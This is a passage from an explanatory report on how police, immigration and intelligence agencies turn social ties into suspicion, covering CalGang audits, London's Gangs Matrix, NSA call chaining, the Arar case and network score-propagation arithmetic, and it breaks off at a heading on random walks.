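After alerting Ben that he was exposed, contact tracers wait for him to test positive before alerting his own contacts, so a mistaken alert to Ben doesn't spread to them. Police could adopt the same rule by requiring separate evidence about Ben before raising his friends' risk scores for knowing him. The NSA's two-hop limit was looser because it let analysts move from a first contact to that person's contacts without separate evidence about the first contact.

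Police could also grade ties by how much time two people spend together, but choosing the weights would be harder. The NHS app's designers began with a plausible formula, and researchers then compared its scores with hundreds of thousands of test results. A police department could compare its scores only with arrests, and where officers patrol skews who gets arrested. Contact tracing has a mild form of this problem, because an alert may prompt people to get tested.

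Police could also let ties expire, but they would largely have to guess when. Linked shootings in Chicago were an average of 125 days apart, which suggests that a tie to a gunshot victim stays relevant for months, but only to the risk of being shot. The Chicago studies give no comparable figure for how long a friendship with an offender remains evidence that someone will offend.

Policy determines how long the penalty lasts. Quarantine ended on a known date, even for someone whose appeal went unanswered. A police department that uses ties only to decide which records to read first imposes a similarly small burden. Removal from the country under the Tren de Aragua memo has no end date.

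Police have no equivalent of the swab, because no test shows whether Ben belongs to a gang or will offend next year. The Shin Bet has used the same tool to track both patients and militants. Within months, test results showed that only a few in every hundred of the patients' contacts were known to be infected. No test shows which of the people near a suspected militant are militants themselves, so an equally high error rate there could go unnoticed for years.

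## How people come to be labelled in gang databases

Contact tracers start from Ana because she tested positive for the virus, whereas a gang unit starts from her because an officer ticked enough boxes on a form, including some about the people she knows. If Ben's risk score later gains points because he knows Ana, those points can be no more reliable than her form.

### What gets a person into CalGang

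California's CalGang is the best documented gang database. Police departments across the state add names to it and search it. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Gang databases* (2026) traces CalGang to a 1987 Los Angeles County system, the first gang database in the country. For years an officer could generally enter anyone who met two of ten criteria. In 2016 the California State Auditor picked 100 people from the records of four agencies and checked whether field notes and arrest reports supported the criteria police had recorded for them.

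| Criterion | What it relies on | Entries checked | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | Own words | 136 | 31 |
| Has gang tattoos | Appearance | 104 | 16 |
| Seen associating with documented members | Association | 98 | 28 |
| Arrested for an offence consistent with gang activity | Conduct | 70 | 29 |
| Seen frequenting gang areas | Association with a place | 63 | 6 |
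| Interview on entering custody | Own words | 35 | 3 |
| Seen wearing gang dress | Appearance | 33 | 7 |
| Seen displaying gang symbols or hand signs | Conduct | 12 | 3 |
| Named by a reliable informant | Someone else's word | 11 | 8 |
| Named by an untested informant | Someone else's word | 1 | 0 |

The two kinds of association made up 161 of the 563 entries, or 29%. According to the Senate committee, lists of criteria have also included appearing in a photograph with gang members, exchanging letters with them, and being on a gang's hit list. An officer who applied the hit-list criterion would treat a gang's intended victim as a likely member.

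The agencies lacked adequate support for 131 of the 563 entries (23%), and on the evidence they could produce, 13 of the 100 people should not have been in the database. The auditors checked only whether the paperwork mentioned a tattoo or a street, and accepted the officer's word that it was gang-related. They did not establish who was a gang member, so some of the 13 may have been members and some of the other 87 may not have been. The number of people whose listing lacked support ranged from 1 in 25 around Santa Clara to 7 in 25 around Sonoma, so other agencies could have been much better or worse.

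In Sonoma, one man was recorded as having admitted gang membership in a jail interview, but according to the interview notes he had denied being a current member and had asked not to be housed with the gang. The only supported criterion was that officers had seen him with documented members, and the evidence for it was that an officer had noticed him in the garage of a house that a documented member had left. In 28 of the 98 entries for associating with gang members, nothing in the file showed that the companions were members, and some files mentioned no companion at all. When the auditors asked Los Angeles police about a missing "reliable source", an official replied that the source was the officer making the entry.

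The auditors also searched the whole database for impossible records. They found 42 people whose birth dates made them less than a year old when police added them, and 28 of these were listed as having admitted being gang members. The dates were almost certainly typing errors that nobody had noticed. Agencies were supposed to review a combined total of 330 records a year, so checking each of the more than 150,000 people in the database once would have taken over 450 years.

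Records also stayed in the database too long. An adult's record was meant to expire after five years, but the period restarted if police added a new criterion. The auditors found 628 people whose expiry dates were beyond the five-year limit, including 257 whose records would have lasted more than another century. One person had an entry dated 9992, so the record was due for deletion in 9997.

The auditors found at least four appeal cases in which an expert's opinion or an official report had relied on CalGang, and three agencies that had used it to screen applicants for jobs or the military. Police officials told the auditors that being listed had little effect, because the database only pointed officers to other documents. *Guilt by Association* (Hofer and Fuentes, 2025) describes a man named Harvey who stood trial over nine shootings. He had been connected to them by his CalGang listing,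 not by physical evidence.

### How one label leads to the next

A criterion such as "seen associating with documented gang members" makes each new label a reason to label someone else. Suppose an officer lists Ana because of a tattoo and a misheard remark. Ben spends time with Ana, which meets one of the two criteria needed for a listing, and a cap in the wrong colour can meet the other. Cara spends time with Ben and owns a similar cap, so she can be listed too. Ben's and Cara's entries correctly record that each was with a listed person, but both entries depend on what the officer thought Ana said.

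California tightened its rules in 2020. An officer must now find two criteria within a year and document a reasonable suspicion that the person actively takes part in a gang, and a supervisor must review the entry. But the association criterion covers being seen with people who are already in the database "or are in the process of being entered". If an officer stops two friends, Ben and Cara, both wearing a colour that the officer links to a gang, each meets the clothing criterion, and each meets the association criterion because the officer is in the process of entering the other. One sighting therefore gives the officer two criteria for each of them, though the officer would still have to explain why the circumstances suggest gang membership.

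The current rules block one such chain. An officer can count Ben's presence at a "gang-related address", but not if the address is gang-related only because a listed person lives there. Visiting a listed cousin at home is therefore not enough to meet that criterion.

Once someone has a gang label, officers may also read other facts differently. The auditors objected to an entry that counted illegal possession of ammunition as a gang-related offence, because California's penal code did not list it as one. The Sonoma official in charge replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". This reply assumes that the person was a gang member, which the arrest was meant to help show. In nine other entries that cited a gang-related arrest, the auditors found no evidence that police had arrested the person.

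Friendship could also stop a record from expiring. Under the rules the auditors examined, a sighting of Ana and Ben together could restart the five-year retention period for both of them. If officers kept seeing them together, neither record would ever expire, even if Ana and Ben committed no offences.

Corrections can spread through CalGang too. The California Department of Justice, which now oversees it, requires agencies to delete a gang and its members from the database if the gang no longer meets the legal definition. More than 100 gangs failed audits in the year to September 2025. Few of the systems described so far have a rule for removing labels that depend on a mistaken label.

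### False entries in Los Angeles

In 2019 a woman in Van Nuys, Los Angeles, learned from a letter that police had identified her son as a gang member. After she complained, a supervisor watched the officer's body-camera video and found that the report was inaccurate. The department removed her son from the database and began an investigation. Prosecutors eventually charged six officers from its Metropolitan Division with falsifying the cards that officers fill in after stopping people in the street.

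According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officer pleads no contest to falsely identifying people as gang members* (2024), prosecutors alleged that Braxton Shaw, one of the six officers charged, had labelled 43 people as gang members even though they had not admitted to being in a gang or had denied it. Shaw pleaded no contest to six felony counts in July 2024. His lawyer had argued that he relied on information from other officers and sources. Courts dismissed the charges against the other five.

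The Los Angeles Times' *Judge tosses case against three LAPD officers charged in gang labeling scandal* (2022) reported that three of those dismissals came after the judge found that the officers had followed what their trainers and supervisors encouraged, and that any fault lay higher up. Police officials testified that the department counted people as "self-admitted" members if their behaviour, clothing or tattoos made their affiliation clear. Under that definition, an officer could record one tattoo as two criteria, a tattoo and an admission. Admission, which looks like the strongest criterion, was also the most common in the auditors' sample.

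Officers also had a reason to find gang members, because the department used field interviews with them as one measure of productivity. The Metropolitan Division made up about 4% of the force but filled in more than 20% of the department's interview cards over 18 months. By December 2020 a judge had dismissed 15 criminal cases because the accused officers were involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses 15 cases involving LAPD officers implicated in gang-framing scandal* (2020).

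The 2016 audit would probably not have caught such cards. The auditors compared the database with the paperwork, so an entry that matched a false card would have passed. Los Angeles had done fairly well, with support for 23 of the 25 people checked, and it was the only one of the four agencies where supervisors reviewed entries in advance. The false card was discovered because the mother received a letter and could dispute the card's contents. State law had required such notices for minors since 2014, but the auditors found that fewer than 3% of the minors or their parents contested the label. The letters they examined did not include the basis for the label.

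### CalGang today

In July 2020 California's attorney general blocked access to every name that Los Angeles police had entered in the state's gang database. LAist (2020) reported that these made up nearly a quarter of the almost 80,000 names in the database. By 30 September 2025 it had shrunk to 9,948 records, and some people had more than one record.

California's police can still label people in in-house databases, which state rules do not cover. A 2017 law gave the state oversight of databases that agencies share, and set rules for them on notice and removal. The sponsor of a 2026 bill to extend those rules to in-house databases told the Senate committee that the number of agencies adding names to CalGang fell from 214 to 19 after the 2017 law, and that many had switched to in-house databases. The bill stalled in committee on 14 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1210* (2026).

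The state's police chiefs opposed the bill, arguing that local gang files contain incomplete and constantly changing material from live investigations, and that notifying the people named could expose those investigations. This is a good reason to delay notice while a case is active, but a weaker reason never to give it. The existing rules already let police withhold notice when it would compromise an investigation.

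The case for CalGang is that it helps investigators in different cities share what they know and makes officers safer. The Department of Justice's annual report gives the number of entries, removals and failed audits, but not the number of crimes the database helped to solve. The public therefore cannot weigh the database's benefits against its errors.

### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. Each borough kept a list of people whom officers linked to gangs. Software gave everyone on the list a "harm score" based on police information such as arrests and convictions, and the score placed them in a red, amber or green band. An officer's judgement that someone was linked to a gang was therefore separate from any finding that they were dangerous. The Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) reported that at any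 time 38% of the people listed had a harm score of zero.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data-protection law, accepted that the Matrix had a valid purpose but found that police were using it unlawfully. According to its enforcement notice, quoted in SCL's *Met Police's use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018), at least some officers presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than one gang-related crime had gang associations. Police guidance also counted being a victim of gang violence as part of a person's crime history when calculating their score. Being attacked could therefore get someone onto the list and then raise their score. The Matrix did not record that they were there as a victim, and police sent the full list to other public bodies and private organisations, which had no way of knowing this.

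In some boroughs, officers who removed a person from the Matrix kept the name on an informal list of "gang associates" on their own computer drives. So an officer could go on treating Ben as a suspect after the police had officially decided that he should not be listed.

London has better evidence of benefit than California. The mayor's review examined more than 7,000 people who had been on the Matrix and found that their offending and their risk of becoming victims both fell, and that the fall in offending continued after they were removed. The review concluded that the Matrix helped to reduce violence. The falls are weaker evidence than they look, because police tend to add people after a run of trouble, when some improvement is likely anyway. A comparison with similar people who were not on the Matrix would be more convincing.

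The police also had good reason to concentrate on gangs. The *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), from the mayor's policing office (MOPAC), reports that 81% of the 2021 shootings in which someone was hit were gang-related. In its statistical model, a person's own offending history was the strongest predictor of being on the Matrix, which counts against the idea that police had listed most people merely because of their friends. But 65% of those listed were in the lowest-risk band.

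The Metropolitan Police reviewed everyone in the green band of the Gangs Matrix in 2019 and removed 488 people for whom they had no current information about gang activity, according to MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021). The regulator said it was satisfied in February 2020. By December 2021 the Matrix held 1,933 people, about half its 2017 peak. In November 2022 the force reached a legal agreement with Liberty, a civil-liberties group that had sued it, and Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* describes a further large cut.

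The Metropolitan Police stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and committed to destroying the data a year later. Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people by the offences linked to them. Ffrench and Whitfield criticise the new tool for the high share of Black people on it, but acknowledge that it is more systematic, that people stay on it for a limited time and that police do not share it with other agencies. Police can link an offence to the wrong person, but Ben can dispute a particular robbery more easily than a general claim that he associates with a gang.

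### Chicago and New York

Chicago's inspector general found police gang labels spread across at least 18 forms and record systems. StateScoop, reporting on the inspector general's 2019 review, put the number of people named at 134,242. The inspector general also found that the department had no way of telling people they had been labelled, no appeal process and no regular procedure for removing outdated entries. Correcting one record could easily leave the others unchanged. WBEZ's *Civilian oversight commission poised to bury CPD’s error-filled gang database* reports that the errors included 13 people recorded as 118 years old and two as 132. According to Truthout (2023), another person was listed as a member of two opposing gangs.

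The police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, agreed with most of the findings but refused to give up the records. In a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Chicago’s inspector general finds the city’s gang database is riddled with errors* (2019), he called gang intelligence "a vital part" of the department's work against violence and promised a new system. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's later review, *OIG Finds That CPD Has Made Minimal Progress*, found that the department had barely begun to build the system and had not clearly explained its value. Truthout reported in 2023 that the city had ended the database.

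New York's Criminal Group Database dates from 2013. Its rule requiring an admission or two independent sources is stricter as written than a points system, but it protects Ben only if the sources provide evidence about him beyond who he associates with. The department revised its rules on nominating, reviewing and removing people in 2023. Truthout, which opposes the database, reports that the police inspector general found no direct link that year between the database and adverse outcomes. That finding supports the department in its dispute with the Legal Aid Society over what the label leads officers to do.

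New York City's surveillance-disclosure law requires the police to publish policies for tools such as the gang database, and a 2025 amendment, Local Law 56, expanded what those policies must cover. The NYPD revised the database's policy in February 2026 to comply.

### Eight points under the Alien Enemies Act

The US form for identifying Tren de Aragua members, the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, assigns points for ties more directly than any of these databases. Sarabia Roman (2025), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave a federal court the full text in *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman*. The ACLU represents Venezuelans challenging their removal. The main items about ties are below, with three others for comparison.

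| What the officer records | Category on the form | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with known members | Association | 2 |
| Appears in group photos with two or more known members | Association | 2 |
| Often seen closely associating with known leaders and members | Association | 2 |
| Posts on social media showing activity with known members | Symbolism | 2 |
| Has tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | Symbolism | 4 |
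| Exchanges messages with known members | Documents and communications | 6 |
| Phones known members about the gang's business | Documents and communications | 10 |
| Takes part in crime with members | Criminal conduct and information | 6 |
| Admits membership to an officer | Self-admission | 10 |

Eight points are enough for validation. At six or seven, the officer has to consult a supervisor and government lawyers before deciding. At five or fewer, the officer should not validate the person, but a low score does not rule out membership, and new information can reopen the case.

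Suppose Ben, a Venezuelan citizen, shares a flat with Ana, whom officers regard as a known member, and they text each other about the rent. The shared flat adds two points and the texts add six, for a total of eight. A phone call counts only if it concerns the gang's business, but the wording on messages also covers "communicating with" known members on any subject. Texting Ana therefore scores as many points as committing a crime with her. The form refers to "known members" in the plural, so a strict reader might require two such flatmates. But it specifies "two or more" only for photographs, so an officer could treat one as enough.

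The form requires extra consultation when every point comes from symbolism or association. Ben doesn't get it because most of his points come from messages. Someone with gang tattoos, gang clothing and a flat shared with known members would have ten points and would get it.

With the texts alone, Ben would have six points and the officer would have to consult. The shared flat brings him to eight, which removes that requirement. But almost everyone who lives with Ana will text her, so once an officer knows about the flat, the messages add very little evidence.

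Ben can reach eight without living with Ana. If he posts a photograph of himself at a party with two known members, an officer could count it both as a group photo and as a social media post, for four points. Messages to either member would bring the total to ten.

The form does not define a "known member", so an officer could validate Ben because of Ana and then use Ben as the known member when scoring his next flatmate. The limit on old evidence would not prevent this, because it requires only that information in at least one category date from the past five years.

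Sarabia Roman's exhibits include a *Miami Herald* report on 238 Venezuelans whom the government accused of gang membership and sent to a prison in El Salvador in March 2025. Officials called them "heinous monsters" but gave the public no evidence against them. The families of three men denied any gang ties, and two said their relatives had never been charged with a crime anywhere. The relatives may be mistaken or protecting someone, and the report does not include any of the men's point totals. But without the scores and the evidence behind them, nobody outside the government could check whether officers had identified the right people.

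The exhibits also show how uncertain the signs of membership were. In 2023 a Border Patrol intelligence unit in El Paso listed tattoos of trains, AK-47 rifles and stars on the shoulders as possible indicators. It concluded that clock and rose tattoos and Chicago Bulls clothing were typical of Venezuelan culture and not definite signs of membership.

In April 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled in the same litigation that people facing removal under the act must receive notice and a chance to challenge it in court. The justices did not decide whether the points reliably identify gang members, but a hearing would at least let Ben ask how the officer knows that Ana is a member.

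## Which ties counterterrorism agencies follow, and how far

Gang officers mostly record people they have seen together, but intelligence agencies can find ties between people no officer has seen, because phone companies log calls for billing. The main US method, contact chaining, traces calls outwards from one suspected phone number. SKYNET, an NSA programme, instead scored phones by their patterns of use.

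### From one number to its contacts' contacts

From 2006 to 2015 the NSA collected call records in bulk from certain US phone companies. Each record held the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not names or what was said. To search the records, an analyst needed a starting number, called a seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to agree that specific facts gave reasonable suspicion that the number was "associated with" a terrorist organisation. Those facts could themselves be ties. For example, a person's likely phone number could become a seed if intelligence reports gave the number and described that person emailing a known suspect to further a terrorist plan.

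The software started from Ana's number, the seed, and returned every number that had been in contact with it. The analyst could then go on to the second and third hops, but the software blocked a fourth. Analysts were looking for unknown members of a plot and for links between people they already suspected.

As under the 2015 act, only the seed had to meet the standard of suspicion. In 2012 a court approved a system that ran these searches automatically for every approved seed and put the results in a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign-intelligence purpose and could start from numbers that nobody suspected. Dan's number could enter the store because he had called Cara, who had called Ben, who had called Ana, and an analyst could then start a new search from it.

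The time limits were also stricter for seeds than for their contacts. Approval of a seed lasted a year, or six months if the user was thought to be American. The NSA had to delete ordinary call records after five years, but it could keep any record that a search had returned.

### How the count grows with each hop

Suppose every phone has 75 new contacts. The first hop then contains 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third 421,875. The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012, so at this rate the corporate store would hold records involving more than 120 million numbers. The real total is smaller because Ana's friends often call each other and the same people.

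But phones also differ in how many contacts they have, which makes the total larger. In a large network where 90 of every 100 phones have 10 contacts each and the other 10 have 110 each, the average is 20. The 90 quiet phones appear on contact lists 900 times, and the 10 busy phones appear 1,100 times, so a tie followed at random leads to a busy phone 55% of the time. The average phone at the end of a tie therefore has 0.55 × 110 + 0.45 × 10 = 65 contacts.

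One of those 65 is the phone that led the analyst there, which leaves 64 new ones. If Ana has 20 contacts, her second hop contains about 20 × 64 = 1,280 numbers. An analyst who assumed that everyone had the average 20 contacts would expect 20 × 19 = 380.

| | Every phone has 20 contacts | Same average, but a tenth of phones are busy |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | 20 | 20 |
| Second hop | 380 | 1,280 |
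| Third hop | 7,220 | 81,920 |

If phones have *m* contacts on average, with variance *v* (a measure of how much the number of contacts differs between phones), a phone at the end of a random tie has *m* + *v*/*m* contacts on average. Here that is 20 + 900/20 = 65. The formula assumes that busy phones are no more likely than others to call each other, and the table does not account for overlap.

In *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023) used a month of records from 1.4 million real phones to calculate how much communication an agency could observe by starting from 0.01% of them, about 140 phones chosen at random. The agency could observe 18.6% of all communications in the network under a two-hop rule and 86.6% under a three-hop rule. The team attributes this reach largely to hubs, because simulated networks with hubs exposed more communications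 than evenly connected ones. Real suspects are not a random sample, and their chains will overlap more if they mostly call each other.

Long chains also provide weaker evidence, because a tie that so many innocent people share cannot have a high likelihood ratio.

### What the call-records programme produced

After the USA FREEDOM Act ended bulk collection in 2015, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request only those within the act's two-hop limit. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the results in 2020. The NSA received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. The 2018 records came from 14 court orders and covered more than 19 million phone numbers.

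POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* notes that this figure covers only late May to December, and that some of the collection may have carried over from orders issued the year before.

Nineteen million numbers from 14 orders is about 1.4 million per order. If each order covered one phone and every phone had the same number of contacts, each would need nearly 1,200 contacts to reach that total, or over 500 if each order covered five phones. Few people call that many numbers in a year, so much of the second hop probably came through businesses. The PCLOB notes that the records include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. If Ben had called Ana, a company that rang him about his car insurance would have been one of her second-hop contacts. If the company had rung Ana directly, everyone else it rang would have been a second-hop contact of hers.

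The NSA's call detail programme cost about $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*). After one, agents vetted a person and decided to take no further action. The other gave new information about a phone number that US authorities already knew about, and it led the FBI to open a foreign-intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

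The NSA stored the 19 million phone numbers without flagging their owners as suspects, so the numbers do not count as false positives. But the records led to only one new investigation in about four years, which is very little for such a large collection.

Members of the board still defended chaining as a method. Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze argued that analysing call records over several hops can "add significant intelligence value to national security investigations". The chairman, Adam Klein, agreed, and expected such records to become more useful as encryption hides what people say. An encrypted message can still leave a record of who contacted whom, and a chain of contacts can lead to a go-between no informant has mentioned.

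This argument for chaining remains plausible despite the poor published record of the one programme devoted to it, because by then the programme's targets had largely stopped using ordinary phone calls. Landau and Lubin (2020) explain that terrorists with mobile phones had moved to internet-based messages, which the NSA collects under a different law, Section 702. They call that law pivotal in tracking and preventing plots. However, Section 702 also lets agencies read messages, so its successes don't show how much chaining contributed.

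### Hubs and mistaken identities

In 2013, researchers at Stanford University collected phone records from several hundred volunteers. Only one pair of volunteers had called each other, but more than 90% were connected through other numbers, and the average volunteer was within two hops of more than 10% of the rest, according to the researchers' account quoted by emptywheel. The most widely shared number was T-Mobile's voicemail line, which linked 17.5% of the volunteers to one another at two hops.

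If all of those volunteers had called the voicemail line, it linked about 3% of all possible pairs at two hops (0.175 × 0.175), so other shared numbers must account for most of the two-hop links. Jonathan Mayer, one of the researchers, told PBS that the volunteers had selected themselves but that the causes of the problem were not specific to them. T-Mobile had 47 million US customers who could use the same voicemail number.

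An agency can remove hubs from its phone records. In the NSA's bulk programme, technicians could remove "high volume" numbers before analysts searched the records. But a doctor's surgery or a taxi firm might have only a few hundred callers, and a cutoff low enough to exclude it could also exclude a shop whose phone a group of plotters uses.

False ties also arise when a record identifies the wrong person or phone. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the programme since 2015, because it could not reliably separate the improper ones from the rest. Some records from phone companies had contained wrong numbers, and the agency had used these to request the contacts of people with no connection to a suspect. An error at the first hop is especially damaging because everything the agency then collects at the second hop comes from the contacts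 of an unconnected person.

Name matching can also wrongly link people to a watchlist. In 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because his name resembled an alias on a watchlist. His office took weeks to clear up the mistake, even though he could telephone the head of the Department of Homeland Security, which few other travellers could do.

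### How a meeting in a café became a label

A genuine tie can still lead to a false accusation. In October 2001 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) were watching Abdullah Almalki, an Ottawa man, as part of an investigation called Project A-O Canada. Officers saw him meet Maher Arar, a software engineer with Canadian and Syrian citizenship, at a café. Arar has said they discussed where to find inexpensive computer equipment. At this point the police knew that Arar was one hop from a suspect, which gave them reasonable grounds to find out who he was.

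The RCMP then asked US authorities to put Arar on a watchlist as an "Islamic extremist individual" suspected of links to al-Qaeda, according to Fox News' *U.S. Sent Canadian to Syrian Prison on Inaccurate Information*. A Canadian public inquiry later found no basis for that description. In the request, the RCMP gave US officials a conclusion about Arar's beliefs and allegiances instead of the observation that he had met with Almalki, which they could have weighed for themselves.

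The description reached the US as cooperation between the two countries was growing. According to the Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2007), Project A-O Canada had begun dealing directly with the FBI in late October 2001, mainly about Almalki. Canadian customs officers examined Arar's computer and electronic organiser, photocopied his documents and gave information to the RCMP. Arar's tie to Almalki also led officials to open records on people one hop further away, when customs uploaded profiles of his wife, Monia Mazigh, and their children to one of its databases.

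In September 2002 US officials arrested Arar while he was changing planes in New York, accused him of belonging to al-Qaeda and deported him to Syria. He spent about a year in jails in Damascus. The inquiry agreed that his captors had tortured him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canadian Wrongly Accused, Probe Finds*. Under torture, Arar falsely confessed to terrorist activity. An official who saw only a summary of the case could have taken the confession as independent support for the label, although Arar was jailed, and so confessed, only because of that label.

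Judge Dennis O'Connor, who led the inquiry, concluded that all indications were that Arar was innocent. The inquiry also found it "very likely" that the RCMP's false information had prompted his deportation, according to JURIST's *Canada judge finds US Arar deportation ‘very likely’ prompted by false RCMP* (2006). The inquiry could not be certain because US officials, who may have had other information, refused to cooperate. The Justice Department's only public explanation was that deporting Arar was "in the best interest of the United States".

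The suspicion about Almalki, the seed, was also unreliable. Canada never charged him. He was detained and tortured in Syria, and in 2017 the Canadian government apologised for any part its officials had played in what happened to him. If the RCMP had been required to send what it observed along with what it concluded, US officials could have seen how weak the case against Arar was, but this would not have corrected the suspicion about Almalki.

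### Relatives and associates on the terrorist watchlist

The main US terrorist watchlist, the Terrorist Screening Dataset, names more than one million people, including about 6,000 Americans. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* takes these figures from a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2025 that federal agencies may nominate "U.S. persons" (chiefly citizens and permanent residents) for the list if they reasonably suspect them of terrorism or if the nominees "are associated with known or suspected terrorists", among other criteria.

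Whether that is guilt by association depends on what the agency must establish about the association, which could be helping Ana buy explosives or just going to school with her. GAO left details of the nomination process, and the number and composition of Americans on the list, out of its public report because agencies considered them sensitive, so outsiders cannot count how many people are listed mainly because of whom they know.

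Guidance leaked in 2014 was more explicit. *This is how the US government classifies people as terrorists*, an article on the document, reported that agencies could list a suspect's immediate family without any further suspicion about them, and could also list associates. The rules may have changed since. But in December 2025 Representative Joaquin Castro introduced a bill that would make the FBI tell Congress how many US persons it had added under exceptions to the reasonable-suspicion standard, according to congress.wiki's *Terrorist Watchlist Modification Review Act* (2025).

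Agencies have good reasons to record relatives. A suspect's husband may know where she is, and an officer who recognises his name at a border may learn something useful. An agency could record Ben for that purpose as Ana's husband in Ana's file. Putting him on the watchlist in his own right exposes him to its consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* describes how airport screeners use subsets of the list to stop people from flying or to select them for extra checks. Agencies may also update the list with what they learn about a listed person during screening. If officers question Ben at an airport and note that he is travelling with Cara, they have recorded a new tie to a listed person. Unless the list distinguishes suspects from relatives, a later reader cannot tell that Cara is two hops from the nearest suspect.

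Since 2025, the range of people whom officials may treat as terrorists has grown. The State Department designated Tren de Aragua a foreign terrorist organisation in February 2025, so a person wrongly identified as a gang member could also be wrongly treated as a terrorist, and the error could then spread to that person's associates. NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum of September 2025, calls for investigations of domestic political violence to cover whole "networks" and their "funding sources". beSpacific's *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing National Security Presidential Memorandum 7* identifies a federal watchlisting centre as one of the bodies carrying out the memorandum. An organisation can act as a hub, placing a donor one hop from everyone who works for it.

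Outside checks have weakened in the same period. By April 2026 the PCLOB had one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's members can read classified records and have helped expose misuse of Section 702. The FBI has admitted, for example, that it improperly searched Section 702 data for people arrested during racial-justice protests in 2020.

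### Link analysis in policing and immigration enforcement

Police departments have adopted similar methods that follow more kinds of ties. The sociologist Sarah Brayne interviewed and observed members of the Los Angeles Police Department over two and a half years, and published the main results in *Big Data Surveillance* (2017). The department used software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to search many separate databases at once. Officers could put a person of interest at the centre of a diagram and see lines to relatives, addresses, cars and phone numbers.

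Brayne calls the people around the edge a "secondary surveillance network". They could appear in it without any police contact of their own if they were linked to the person at the centre. Automatic cameras brought in more people by recording the number plate of every passing car, whether or not anyone suspected the driver. If Cara lent Ben her car and Ben drove it past a camera, a later search on Ben could lead an officer to Cara.

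Older police databases mostly contained people whom officers had stopped, arrested or interviewed, and Brayne found that newer systems had lowered the threshold for inclusion. Her fieldwork is strong evidence of what the systems contained and how officers used them, but it covers only one department about a decade ago. It was not designed to measure how often a search led police to act against someone at the edge of a diagram, or how many crimes the diagrams helped to solve.

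In immigration enforcement, officers can use one person's ties to find the next target. Houssiau and colleagues note that the US Border Patrol was allowed to use a person's call logs to look for other people without legal status among their contacts. Officers can check immigration status against government records, so a mistake about it is easier to catch than one about gang membership. But those records can be wrong or out of date, and the search still covers lawful residents and citizens who know the first person.

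Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the US, has long used Palantir software to manage its investigations and connect records about people. In April 2025 it awarded the company a contract of about $30 million, running to September 2027, for a new platform called ImmigrationOS. The platform's stated purposes include prioritising people for removal and tracking who has left the country. The public contract documents do not specify how much weight, if any, the platform gives to a person's ties.

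## How scoring algorithms spread suspicion through a network

A contact chain gives an analyst a list of phone numbers but no way to tell which to look at first. A propagation algorithm scores every name in the network. The main families of these algorithms are neighbour averaging, random walk with restart, belief propagation and graph neural networks.

### Averaging the neighbours

The simplest rule sets a person's score to the average score of the people they know, weighted by the strength of each tie:

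score of *i* = (sum of *w*ᵢⱼ × score of *j*) ÷ (sum of *w*ᵢⱼ)

Here *j* runs over everyone tied to *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ might be the number of calls between *i* and *j*. Seeds keep a fixed score, 1 for a known offender and 0 for someone known to be innocent. The computer gives everyone else a starting score and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

In the line of four, Ana is an offender with a score of 1, the ties are equally strong, and the other three start at 0. After one round Ben has 0.5, the average of Ana's 1 and Cara's 0. Cara reaches 0.25 in the second round, and Dan, who knows only Cara, reaches 0.25 in the third. By the twentieth round Dan is at 0.92. If the rounds continue, all three scores approach 1 because Ana's is the only fixed score. In a network of any size, the same happens to everyone connected to a seed if only offenders carry labels.

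A record of innocence prevents this. If an investigator had cleared Dan and fixed his score at 0, Ben's score would settle at 0.67 and Cara's at 0.33. But gang databases and watchlists are lists of suspects, so they seldom include people who have been cleared and whose scores could be fixed at 0.

The other way to stop everyone reaching 1 is to weaken suspicion at each hop. If the rule halves every average, the scores have to satisfy three equations:

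Ben = (1 + Cara) ÷ 4
Cara = (Ben + Dan) ÷ 4
Dan = Cara ÷ 2

The solution is 7/26 for Ben, 2/26 for Cara and 1/26 for Dan.

| Rule and labels | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, only Ana labelled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average, Dan cleared | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Halved average, only Ana labelled | 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Halved average, Dan wrongly labelled an offender | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

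The false label on Dan more than quadruples Cara's score. It also raises Ben's, though Ben has never met Dan. None of these numbers is a probability, and no evidence about offenders supports the choice to halve each average. If the rule multiplied each average by 0.9 instead of 0.5, Dan would score 0.46 instead of 0.04 even without the false label.

### Random walk with restart

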